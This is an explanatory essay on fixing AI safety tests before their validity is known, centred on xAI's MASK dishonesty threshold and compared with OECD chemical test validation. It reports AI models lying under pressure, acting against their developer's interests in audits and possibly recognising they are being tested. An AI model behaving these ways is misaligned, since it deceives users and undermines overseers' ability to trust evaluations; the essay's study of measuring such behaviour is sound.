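# Standardizing AI safety evaluations before their measurement validity is established

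## What does it mean to fix a test before knowing what it measures?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm, or how it tends to behave. Developers, governments and standards bodies have begun to write rules that require a company to run a particular test, publish the result or hold back a model that scores badly. A common test makes results easier to compare and obligations easier to enforce. It also gives the results an authority that may be unwarranted, because people often standardize a test before finding out what it measures. Chemical regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades.

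xAI, the company behind the Grok models, supplies a small and clear case. In August 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), its own rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. One of the risks in it is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. For that risk the framework set a single numerical condition: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

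MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public set of questions for testing honesty. The tester puts the model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie and records its answer. The tester then finds out in a separate conversation what the model believes and compares the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the full set has more than 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure, including requests for invented statistics and chances to double down on an earlier falsehood.

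Grok 4.1 passed the test in November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before it answers and 0.46 for the version that answers directly, compared with 0.43 for the older Grok 4. A month later, xAI kept the same test and limit in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI.

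Grok met the framework's limit by scoring below 0.5 on MASK. Judging whether that limit helps prevent loss of control requires knowing how many of the models that really do pose this danger would also score below 0.5. The framework gives no estimate, and nobody can supply one, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous in this way on which to try the test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That may be too harsh, since a model that lies readily under pressure is presumably harder to supervise, but Grok's score cannot settle the disagreement.

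### Construct, reliability and validity

In psychological and educational testing, a construct is the property that a test is supposed to measure, such as toxicity to humans or the ability to help with a cyberattack. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs from things an observer can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning, for example, is a construct, so it has to be measured through a proxy such as accuracy on the questions in one algebra textbook. In xAI's rule, the rate of contradicted beliefs is a proxy for a tendency to deceive, which is itself a proxy for the risk of losing control. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this kind of chain in AI testing a "proxy-of-a-proxy".

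Reliability is the extent to which a test gives the same result when repeated, in one laboratory or in several. When people or other models do the grading, it includes agreement between graders, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats separately from the question of what the grades mean. Reliability already matters in the Grok case, where xAI used 1,000 questions. If we treat these as a random sample of all questions of that kind, a score near one half has a standard error of about 0.016, so another sample could easily have moved the score of 0.49 past the limit.

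More questions would shrink that error, but they wouldn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a regulator screened liquids for eye damage by measuring their acidity. Any laboratory with a calibrated meter would get nearly the same reading for the same liquid, year after year. But concentrated benzalkonium chloride, a common disinfectant, can injure the eye badly at a roughly neutral acidity, so it would pass the test every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks, which can give reproducible scores while leaving out much of what they should cover.

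*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark in which a model works for a church that knows it has rodents. When a visitor asks, the model admits to a minor pest problem but makes up reassuring details, such as that the pests never come near the sanctuary. MASK checks the answer against only one proposition, that the staff know about the rodents. The model did not deny this, so the grading rule marks the answer as honest, and would do so every time it was applied.

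Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test result as a measure of the construct, for a stated use. This definition follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations have published jointly since 1966, according to *Testing Standards* from one of the three, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Validity can fail in two main ways, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives their standard names. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out part of the construct, as MASK leaves out the invented details about the rodents. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also depend on something outside the construct.

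Role-play is a likely source of the second failure. In another MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("I snap to attention") and a false assurance. MASK counts this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably writing fiction. Skill at following instructions may be another source. A later model, Grok 4.20, had a lower dishonesty rate of 0.27 on a modified version of MASK, and xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that the improvement was "possibly due to improved instruction-following".

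The words "for a stated use" matter in the definition because the same measurement can support one conclusion well and another poorly. An extremely acidic liquid will very probably harm the eye, so a strongly acidic reading on the meter is good grounds for a warning label, but a neutral reading is poor grounds for declaring a liquid safe. Salaudeen and colleagues use the International Mathematical Olympiad to show this for AI. A high score on its problems is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

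Whether MASK is valid therefore depends on what it is used for. Smith and colleagues accept that its errors matter less for comparing the general honesty of several models, where real differences will probably still show, than for labelling a particular answer as deceptive. Deciding whether to release a model is a third use, and evidence for the other two does not carry over to it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that adding a decision rule, or an assumption about how common the problem is, creates a new use that needs its own evidence. Denny Borsboom and colleagues, whose dissent Salaudeen and colleagues note, do not tie validity to use. They hold that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The dispute matters little for a regulator, because a release rule based on a score is a use of that score on either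 view.

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts what happens outside the test. Safety rules need this kind of evidence most, but it is scarce. *Lies We Can See* (2026) includes a rough check on MASK. It had 12 models play a game in which an impostor must mislead the other players, then compared each model's success as impostor with its MASK honesty score. Two models with nearly equal honesty scores, 55 and 58, won 36.5% and 66.7% of their games as impostor. With only 12 models, the paper draws no conclusion about whether MASK predicts success at the game. That caution is right, since winning takes skill at deception as well as willingness to deceive.

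### Ability and tendency

AI evaluations divide along the same line between skill and willingness. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help someone else do it. For Grok 4.1, xAI used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and a set of hacking challenges. The model answered 61% of the virology questions correctly, compared with 22% for human experts, and solved 39% of the hacking challenges. xAI removed the model's safeguards first, because the aim was to measure the most the model can do. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out, a process known as elicitation.

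An alignment evaluation, or propensity evaluation, tests how a model tends to behave when it could behave otherwise. Examples include MASK and the automated audit in the Grok 4.20 card, in which a software tool builds detailed scenarios that push the model towards misbehaviour and xAI counts how often it misbehaves. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4. Testers have to distinguish each tendency from similar ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example, gives credit in its scoring rubric to studies that can tell strategic deception from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Testers also have to worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Grok 4.20's output included such a suspicion in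 9% of the audits, and xAI concedes that the model may have had others that did not appear in its output. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's scenarios looked like real instructions from a deployed product, the larger and newer models mostly judged them implausible.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on the share of dangerous models the test catches, which can't be learned from the pass itself. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Two versions of a test each wrongly fail 10% of the safe models, but one catches 90% of the dangerous models and the other catches 20%.

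| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 90% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, fail | 180 | 40 |
| Dangerous, pass | 20 | 160 |
| Safe, fail | 80 | 80 |
| Safe, pass | 720 | 720 |
| Dangerous share of those that pass | 20 of 740, about 3% | 160 of 880, about 18% |

In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous models before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly fails, then the chance that a passing model is dangerous is

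*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Passing the first test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. Passing the second lowers it only to about 18%, so the regulator learns very little. The 20% starting figure is arbitrary, but the first test would still be much more informative with a different one. If half of all models were dangerous, a pass would lower the chance to 10% on the first test and 47% on the second.

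The two tests look much alike from the outside, since each produces a score and a verdict and might give identical results in every laboratory that ran it. Repeating the weak test does not help if it misses the same models each time. The weak test even looks more agreeable in use because it passes 880 models, while the strong one passes 740. Telling them apart requires validation, the process of establishing a test's reliability and relevance for a stated purpose. Before the OECD (the intergovernmental body that issues official chemical test methods) adopts a new test, toxicologists do part of this validation by running the test on reference chemicals whose hazards they already know.

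AI testers have few equivalents of a reference chemical. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of models they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or as honest. They are writing about deception detectors, but the shortage makes it just as hard to estimate what share of dangerous models MASK would catch.

### Five things a standard can fix

"Standardizing evaluations" can mean quite different commitments. There are at least five things that a rule or standard can fix:

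1. Vocabulary: what terms such as "capability" or "incident" mean.
2. Reporting: which results a developer discloses, and with how much detail about the way it obtained them.
3. The procedure for choosing and running tests: the steps a tester must follow, whichever test it is.
4. A named test: everyone runs the same one.
5. A pass mark: the score at which a rule attaches a consequence to the result.

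Scores mean little unless evaluators report how they ran the test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks and concludes that their scores depend on how the tester ran them, so a score alone is not a property of the model. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues propose a common procedure in which every evaluator first defines the concept, the context of use and the metric, then turns those definitions into measurement instructions and applies them to actual cases. This procedure leaves the choice of test open. xAI's 2025 frameworks named four public tests of dangerous capability without setting a limit on any of them, but did set a pass mark for MASK.

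One document can fix several parts of a test at once. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It defines its terms, describes a test method and requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's outputs to be free of 31 listed risks.

Rules further down the list depend more on validity. Developers can agree on a glossary without relying on any test, but when a regulator sets a pass mark, release decisions depend on the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Still, it would be a mistake to wait for validity before standardizing anything, because researchers may need some agreement on method to find out what a test measures. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recall that early thermometers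 gave different readings, which pushed their makers to build better instruments, and that calibrating them taught people more about temperature itself.

xAI has since moved back up the list. The loss-of-control section of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June 2026, refers to "a set of benchmarks" that the company reviews regularly, and names neither MASK nor a limit. xAI still runs a version of the test, with new grading that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on it, a figure that xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90% for the next model. The drop from 27% combines a new model with a new way of grading, so it is no measure of how much more honest Grok became. Had xAI kept its old limit of one in two for the regraded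 test, a model could lie about 75 times as often as Grok 4.5 and still pass.

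## How does a chemical test become an official method?

xAI dropped its limit on the MASK honesty test less than a year after setting it, and needed nobody's agreement to do so. A chemical company has no such freedom with an official toxicity test. Many countries take these tests from the OECD, which has 38 member countries and runs a Test Guidelines Programme. A test guideline is an official description of how to carry out one test, for instance how to find out whether a liquid burns skin or whether a pesticide stops water fleas from reproducing. Each member country appoints a national coordinator, and the coordinators have to approve a guideline before it takes effect.

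### Tested once, accepted everywhere

In 1981 the OECD adopted a legally binding decision called Mutual Acceptance of Data. It requires each member country, when assessing a chemical, to accept data from tests done in other member countries, provided the tests followed an OECD guideline and good laboratory practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and quality control. *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34 on Validation of new and updated Test Methods* (Kovatch, 2024) sums the rule up as "tested once, accepted everywhere". Governments still decide which hazards a company must test for and what to conclude from the results. But where a guideline exists, they can't ask a company in an OECD country to use a different method.

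A manufacturer that sells in twenty member countries can therefore pay for one study instead of several. The same rule makes an official test hard to remove. Member countries must accept its results, but they don't have to accept results from a better test until the coordinators adopt it. A country that loses confidence in a guideline can stop asking for that kind of data, but it can't impose a replacement on its own. It also has to keep accepting data that companies elsewhere produce with the old method, though it may give them little weight. Laboratories have also bought the equipment and trained their staff, and regulators have years of past results to compare with new ones. A mistake made at adoption can therefore last a long time, and it affects every member country at once.

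### What validation has to establish

In 1996, experts at an OECD workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on eight principles for validating new tests. Work on more detailed advice began in 1998 and led to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), usually known as Guidance Document 34. It covers animal and cell tests for effects on human health or the environment.

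Validation under this document examines a test's reliability and its relevance. Relevance, which is close to what psychologists call validity, covers how well the test measures or predicts the harm in question and whether the result is useful for the stated purpose. The developer must also describe the limits of the test's relevance, such as its domain of applicability, which is the range of substances for which it works. Some tests can identify harmful substances but can't show that a substance is harmless.

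A test can complete this process and still be unfit for use. The OECD glossary distinguishes a "validated" test, whose reliability and relevance have been measured, from a "valid" one, whose reliability and relevance are good enough for a defined purpose. People often say "validated" when they mean "valid", which matters when a company advertises a test.

### From one laboratory to a guideline

The search for a replacement for the rabbit skin test illustrates the steps. ECVAM, the European Commission's centre for validating alternatives to animal tests, led most of the work in the 1990s.

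Developers begin by stating what the test is for and why it should work. For example, corrosive chemicals kill skin cells in two main ways. Extreme acids and alkalis destroy the skin's outer barrier, while other substances pass through it quickly and poison the cells beneath. Several developers therefore proposed putting the chemical on a layer of laboratory-grown human skin and measuring how many cells survived. The OECD prefers tests that have such a biological link to the harm, although it also allows tests that only correlate with it.

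The organisers then write a protocol detailed enough for someone new to the test to follow. It includes the rule for turning a measurement into a conclusion about the chemical, which toxicologists call a prediction model. In the skin test, a chemical is classed as corrosive if cell survival falls below a set threshold after a set exposure time. Organisers should fix this rule before the main trial, and must document and justify any later change. Otherwise they could move the threshold after seeing the results and make the test look better than it is.

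Prevalidation is a small trial in which at least one laboratory other than the developer's tries the protocol. The OECD recommends it because tests that did well in their developer's laboratory, or on a narrow range of chemicals, have often done worse in larger trials. Afterwards the organisers can proceed to a full trial, send the test back for more work or abandon it. If the existing evidence is strong enough, they can skip the full trial and go to independent review. In the mid-1990s, two or three laboratories tried three candidate tests for skin corrosion on 50 chemicals. The results were promising, and reviewers recommended a full trial after some refinements.

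A full trial needs reference chemicals, substances whose hazard is already known. They should range from strongly harmful to harmless and represent the kinds of substance that regulators will later want to test. Good ones are hard to find, and ECVAM took almost a year to select and obtain 60 with reliable rabbit data, half of them corrosive. The selection committee avoided filling the list with extreme acids and alkalis, since a pH meter can identify those without a skin test. An outside organisation then replaced the names with codes, and the laboratories submitted their results before anyone revealed the names.

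"Already known" usually means known from animal tests. Human evidence comes mostly from accidents, workplaces and a few volunteer studies. People seldom record exposures that did no harm, so this evidence can't show how often a test wrongly flags a harmless chemical. Where human data are missing, the OECD accepts the animal result as the default reference, so a new test's score depends on how often it agrees with the animal test. Suppose the animal test is right about people 80% of the time. A new test that was always right about people would agree with it only 80% of the time, and would score lower than a test that reproduced every animal result, including the wrong ones.

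In the ring trial, several laboratories run the same protocol on the same coded samples. According to the OECD, three or four laboratories are enough in many cases. The organisers check whether the laboratories agree and how often their results match the reference data. In 1996 and 1997, ECVAM's trial compared four skin corrosion tests against criteria set in advance. A human skin model called EPISKIN and a test that measures electrical resistance across rat skin met the criteria. A third test, CORROSITEX, worked for too limited a range of chemicals and predicted poorly. The fourth, a skin model called Skin², was not sensitive enough to corrosive chemicals, although the US Department of Transportation had already accepted its protocol.

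Ring trials also show how far apart two results must be before the difference means anything. In 1994, 48 laboratories measured how chemicals affect the reproduction of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. Ten of them had repeated their tests with a chemical called 3,4-dichloroaniline, which allowed the organisers to separate two sources of variation in the EC50, the concentration that halves the number of offspring. Repeats within a laboratory had a variance of 12.36, and differences between laboratories added 38.40. Two results for the same chemical should then differ, 95% of the time, by no more than

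within one laboratory: 1.96 × √2 × √12.36 ≈ 10 micrograms per litre;

between laboratories: 1.96 × √2 × √(12.36 + 38.40) ≈ 20 micrograms per litre.

The OECD first adopted a water flea guideline in 1984, and a European trial the next year found that results varied unacceptably between laboratories. Researchers then studied the fleas' genotype, food and culture medium, and the OECD adopted a new guideline in 1998. Even with the improved test, if one laboratory reported an EC50 of 30 and another reported 45, a regulator could not tell whether the two samples really differed.

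For tests on wildlife, the OECD asks mainly for this kind of agreement between laboratories, because it considers a test on the species of concern inherently relevant. That reasoning is only partly convincing. In a trial of a test on duckweed, a small floating plant, 37 laboratories measured how two chemicals slowed its growth. The trial gave good evidence about how consistently laboratories can measure harm to duckweed, but none about the other floating plants that regulators use duckweed to represent.

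After the ring trial, a panel of scientists with no stake in the test should review all the data and describe where the test is useful and where it isn't. Its members don't have to agree, but their report should explain any dissent. The sponsor of the validation study, which may be a government body or a company, then decides whether to recommend the test to regulators. Some trials have had less review than this. Nobody formally peer-reviewed the duckweed trial, and only workshop participants reviewed the water flea results.

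Adopting a method takes negotiation among governments as well as scientific judgement. An OECD member country, the European Commission or an industry association can propose a guideline. An expert group drafts it and separates the steps every laboratory must follow from those left to professional judgement. The national coordinators then comment on the draft, sometimes in several rounds, before they approve it. The European Union adopted the two successful skin corrosion methods in 2000, but the OECD's members could not agree on them, mainly because the descriptions required the exact set-ups used in the trial. Experts rewrote the descriptions in more general terms, and the methods became Test Guidelines 430 and 431.

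In 2005 the OECD did not require a test to complete validation and peer review before becoming a guideline. But it discouraged regulators from accepting a test that had bypassed validation, and asked for a written justification when they accepted one.

### Older tests and similar tests

Most guidelines in force in 2005 described tests that laboratories had used routinely for years and that regulators had accepted without formal validation by modern criteria. Toxicologists call this validation by convention. The OECD defends such tests by saying that they have long yielded relevant information about toxicity. Long use shows that laboratories can run a test and that regulators can work with its results, but it is much weaker evidence that the test detects the hazards it should, unless somebody has compared its results with actual harm. Yet several of these older methods, including the rabbit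 eye test, became the standard against which toxicologists judge new ones, so a new test may be judged against a method that never went through the same validation.

In a retrospective assessment, reviewers examine an older test without starting again. They collect published and unpublished results, obtain the original protocols and analyse the raw data independently. They then judge the test by the same principles as a new one, and ask for new experiments only where the evidence has gaps. Laboratories may have used different versions of the protocol, so the reviewers must decide which results they can combine. Raw data may also have been lost.

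For a new test that closely resembles a validated one, the OECD offers a shorter route based on performance standards. These set out the essential features the new test must share with the original, a minimum list of reference chemicals, and the accuracy and reliability it must reach on them. The skin corrosion work soon needed a similar route, because EPISKIN's producer took it off the market around the time of the trial. ECVAM supported a smaller "catch-up" study of another skin model, EpiDerm, in which three laboratories blind-tested a subset of the original 60 chemicals and got almost the same results as with EPISKIN. The experts who drafted the guideline later chose 12 reference chemicals for judging future skin models.

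Performance standards also reduce dependence on any one product. The OECD will not adopt a guideline that only the owner of a patented instrument or process can carry out, but it can describe the method in general terms and set standards for any version to meet. This shorter route to validation still depends on the original validation, because a similar test will tend to share the original's blind spots, and a short list of chemicals may not reveal them.

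### The MCF-7 trial

MCF-7 cells come from a human breast tumour and multiply when exposed to oestrogen. CertiChem, a testing company, used them to look for chemicals that imitate the hormone. In a letter of 4 June 2004, the company described its test as sensitive and reproducible and nominated it for validation by two US government bodies that evaluate alternatives to animal tests. The organisers developed the protocol further, then ran a trial with laboratories in the United States, Japan and Korea.

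The validation trial of the MCF-7 cell proliferation test stopped in 2011 because the laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. By then the work had cost more than $4 million. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, traces the failure to a relatively "minor" difference in procedure. The organisers reported the trial in NICEATM's *Draft Validation Study Report MCF-7 Cell Proliferation Test Method* (2012).

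Stopping was the right decision. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, governments would have had to accept results from any laboratory that followed the guideline, and whether a chemical counted as hormonally active could have depended on which laboratory tested it. Regulators still had a way to test for oestrogenic effects, since US agencies accepted another cell test, BG1Luc, in 2012. But the organisers found the problem too late. A careful transfer to one other laboratory might have exposed a small difference in procedure like this one before they paid for a full international trial.

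The MCF-7 study also cost at least eight times the average for a validation study, which Harrill puts at $300,000 to $500,000.

### Is formal validation too slow?

Even a typical study is a serious burden for a university laboratory or a small company. Harrill reports that funding is hard to get and to keep when timetables slip, that losing key staff often causes long delays, and that shipping samples across borders remains difficult. The steps from proposal to approved guideline take three to eight years in total by Kovatch's figures, if they run one after another. Companies keep using the old test until a better one is approved, even though the old one may be less accurate or crueler to animals. Some people in the field have suggested making ring trials optional.

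Dropping the trials would save less time than it seems, because most of the delay can come after the laboratories have finished. Laboratories completed the experimental work on a fish gill cell test in under two years, by 2016, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2021. The ring trial of KeratinoSens, a test for skin allergy, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the test was not adopted until 2015.

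A more promising answer is to check whether a test is ready before paying for a large trial. The 2005 guidance already called for a detailed protocol, a decision rule, repeatable results in one laboratory and a first attempt to transfer the test to other laboratories. But developers and officials have not always meant the same thing by "ready". The OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023) distinguishes readiness for validation, for work on a guideline and for regulatory use. A test might be ready for validation long before it is ready for regulatory use.

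Harrill describes draft readiness criteria that would make the early checks more specific. Developers would state the intended regulatory use, identify the critical steps in the protocol and show how much variation each step can tolerate. They would also report how well results repeat in their own laboratory over time, what happened when at least one other laboratory tried the method, and whether anyone independent had audited the data. The item on critical steps looks most useful given the MCF-7 trial, although nobody can know whether it would have caught that problem. Organisers could use the answers to drop a weak test early, without turning them into a score.

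Smaller trials are the other way to save money. Harrill reports that some recent studies of transfer between laboratories used only two or three laboratories. However, smaller trials are more likely to miss problems that affect only some laboratories. If a share *q* of all laboratories would have trouble with a protocol, a trial with *n* randomly chosen laboratories has a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects one laboratory in five, the chance is 36% with two laboratories, 49% with three and 89% with ten. Small trials are therefore safest when the developer has already searched the protocol thoroughly for weak points, which is the purpose of readiness checks.

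Organisers can also reduce the amount of testing by measuring agreement between laboratories separately from accuracy. All the laboratories need to test some chemicals in common, but they don't all need to test the whole list. In the later phases of the BG1Luc validation, every laboratory tested 41 substances and the lead laboratory alone tested another 25.

Governments have been cautious about going further. At the December 2022 workshop that led to the 2023 report, there was limited support for a lighter process, even for tests that regulators would use only in combination with others. Some participants proposed a category called "technical validation" for tests that had a clear biological basis, gave reproducible results over time, worked in at least one laboratory with no experience of them and passed blind testing. Others wanted more time to consider it. In January 2023 the OECD publicly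 called on its members to increase funding for validation.

The revision of Guidance Document 34 began the same year. By September 2025 the expert group had drafted readiness templates for cell-based tests and for computer models. It plans to attach them to the new document for organisers to adapt. Kovatch's list of questions for the revision included whether readiness checks could replace prevalidation, and whether a trial with three or more laboratories and a large set of chemicals is always necessary. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a programme note from a European society for toxicology without animals, gives 2027 as the expected completion date, so the 2005 document remains the OECD's guidance at the end of 2026.

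## What happened when chemical tests were made official first and examined later?

Most of the animal tests that regulators rely on never went through the steps just described. In *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (2026), Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues conclude that governments adopted them based largely on historical precedent. The two best-known examples are the LD50 test for poisoning and the Draize test for eye damage. The OECD made both official in 1981. It deleted its original LD50 method in 2002 and kept revising the Draize test.

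### The LD50 test

The LD50 is the dose of a substance that would kill half of a large group of animals. Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, proposed it as a replacement for the "minimal lethal dose", which some pharmacologists used to mean the dose that kills an occasional animal and others the dose that kills every animal. For cocaine in mice, the dose that killed every animal was almost four times the dose that killed an occasional one, and for dysentery toxin it was about 20 times.

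Trevan also worked out how much chance affects the result. If a laboratory gives 30 mice exactly the LD50, the number that die has a standard deviation of √(30 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.7. Chance alone could produce anywhere from 7 to 23 deaths, so measuring the LD50 precisely requires many animals.

Trevan wanted the number for the narrow purpose of comparing batches of drugs that nobody could yet make in pure form. Suppose it takes twice as much of one batch of digitalis, a heart drug made from foxglove, as of another to kill half the frogs. The first batch is about half as strong, so a doctor can double the dose. It hardly matters whether frogs and people are equally sensitive, because the test compares two batches of the same drug. The difference between species matters much more when a regulator uses an LD50 from rats to decide whether an industrial solvent should carry a poison label.

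Laboratories had long used the LD50 for drugs, cosmetics and pesticides when the OECD adopted Guideline 401, "Acute Oral Toxicity", on 12 May 1981 in its first set of test guidelines. It called for at least three dose levels with five male and five female animals at each, usually rats, and at least 14 days of observation. The OECD wrote in the guideline that the LD50 was a fairly coarse measure with very limited relevance to humans. Four months later, a European directive took effect, classing chemicals by their LD50 in milligrams per kilogram of body weight: "very toxic" below 25, "toxic" below 200 and "harmful" below 2,000.

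Carstensen, Knudsen and Meyer, three toxicologists at Denmark's National Food Institute, soon objected in *The regulatory use of the LD50 test* that the test was far more elaborate than this use required. They accepted the design as a way of finding an LD50, but the regulator only had to place a chemical in one of a few broad classes, and the "harmful" class alone covered a tenfold range of doses. A laboratory could start with a low dose in a few animals, double it every few hours and stop when animals began to die. Only chemicals near a boundary would need more testing. Eventually, they wanted to replace the LD50 with a score based on the animals' symptoms.

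The OECD was slow to act on this kind of criticism. In 1987 it cut the number of animals per test from 30 to 20. The British Toxicology Society had already proposed an alternative, the fixed dose procedure, in 1984. In this procedure, the laboratory looks for clear signs of poisoning at one of several set doses and avoids doses likely to kill. This method did go through validation, first in Britain and then internationally, and became Guideline 420 in July 1992. By 1998 the OECD had adopted two more alternatives, Guidelines 423 and 425.

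For ten years the old test, Guideline 401, and its first replacement were both official. In 1999 OECD members agreed in principle to delete Guideline 401, but they first had to find out why regulators needed the data and revise the three alternatives to meet all those needs. Questions about mixtures and the law caused further delay. The revised alternatives took effect on 17 December 2001, and the deletion followed exactly a year later to give laboratories and governments time to get used to the new methods.

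OECD members deleted the original method mainly for animal welfare, not because they had found that it predicted human poisoning badly. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) described the method as scientifically sound but designed without real thought for the animals' suffering.

Laboratories stopped using the 1981 procedure, but regulators still classify chemicals by the quantity it measured, the LD50. Countries agreed on a common system of hazard classes, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), with boundaries at LD50s of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. According to the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), the text of the revised Guideline 420, these cut-offs were one of the two reasons for revising it, and laboratories now give the animals those same four doses. Guideline 425 still estimates the LD50, but with fewer animals.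 ICCVAM, the US committee that evaluates alternatives to animal tests, recommended in 2003 that federal agencies use it instead of the conventional test.

LD50 values are less stable than the classes suggest. In *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) examined 2,441 chemicals with more than one result on record. A repeat study put a chemical in the same hazard class only about 60% of the time. They estimate that a single LD50 could be off by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so a chemical measured at 5 milligrams per kilogram, the boundary of the most toxic class, could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 8.7. A few disagreements were much larger. Two studies of thiourea gave LD50s of 20 and 1,860 milligrams per kilogram, which the 1981 directive would classify as "very toxic" and "harmful" respectively.

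The 60% figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers often couldn't tell whether two identical values came from two studies or from one study copied into two databases, so they kept only one, which may have removed some real agreement. They found no property of the chemicals that explained the variation, and suspected that differences between animals or protocols caused it. Their records lacked the details to test this, but by 1981 toxicologists knew that an LD50 could shift with the animals' strain, age and diet, and with room temperature.

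### The Draize rabbit eye test

John Draize and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described their eye test in 1944. The FDA adopted it in 1961, and it became OECD Guideline 405 in 1981. A technician puts a tenth of a millilitre of the substance inside a rabbit's lower eyelid, holds the lids together for a second and leaves the other eye untreated for comparison. Someone then examines the eye after 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and if necessary for up to three weeks.

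The examiner judges the eye by sight, scoring the cloudiness of the cornea from 0 to 4, damage to the iris from 0 to 2, redness from 0 to 3 and swelling from 0 to 4. A redness score of 1, for example, means the blood vessels look definitely fuller than normal, and a 2 means a deeper crimson in which single vessels are hard to make out. Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues (2017), in *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits*, report that people recognised this subjectivity as a problem when the FDA adopted the test. The agency issued an illustrated guide for graders in 1964.

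Under the GHS, the laboratory averages each rabbit's scores from 24, 48 and 72 hours. With three rabbits, a chemical counts as an irritant if at least two of them average 1 or more for the cornea or the iris, or 2 or more for redness or swelling. It counts as causing serious eye damage if two rabbits average at least 3 for the cornea or more than 1.5 for the iris, if any rabbit's cornea ever scores 4, or if any effect remains on day 21.

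A single judgement can therefore change the outcome. Suppose three rabbits have average redness scores of 2, 2 and 1 and no other notable effects, so the chemical is classified as an irritant. If the examiner had given the second rabbit a 1 instead of a 2 at one of the three readings, its average would have been 1.67 and the chemical would have needed no label. The *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* describes many borderline studies in which one score in one animal changes the classification.

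Ten years before the OECD adopted the test, *Study of intra- and interlaboratory variability* (Weil and Scala, 1971) provided evidence that laboratories got different results. Twenty-four laboratories tested nine substances. According to the 2026 review by Karmaus and colleagues, the coefficient of variation between laboratories, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 42% to 59%. If the laboratories' average score for a substance was 40 and the coefficient was 50%, one laboratory could report 20 and another 60 without either result being unusual. Repeat tests within the same laboratory also varied, by 38% in one set of data and by 3% to 65% in another.

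Defenders of the test often dismissed the 1971 results because they predated the OECD guideline and the rules on good laboratory practice. European law later made newer data available by requiring companies to submit their safety studies, and the authorities published much of the content. *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) used these data and found 491 substances with at least two Draize results that could be assigned to a GHS class. The GHS lets regulators split irritants into 2A, for ordinary irritants, and 2B, for mild ones whose effects clear within a week. The table gives the chance of each result in another test of the same substance, rounded to the nearest per cent.

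| One test found | Another finds serious damage | Another finds irritant (2A) | Another finds mild irritant (2B) | Another finds no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious damage | 73% | 16% | under 1% | 10% |
| Irritant (2A) | 4% | 33% | 4% | 59% |
| Mild irritant (2B) | under 1% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| No hazard | 1% | 4% | 2% | 94% |

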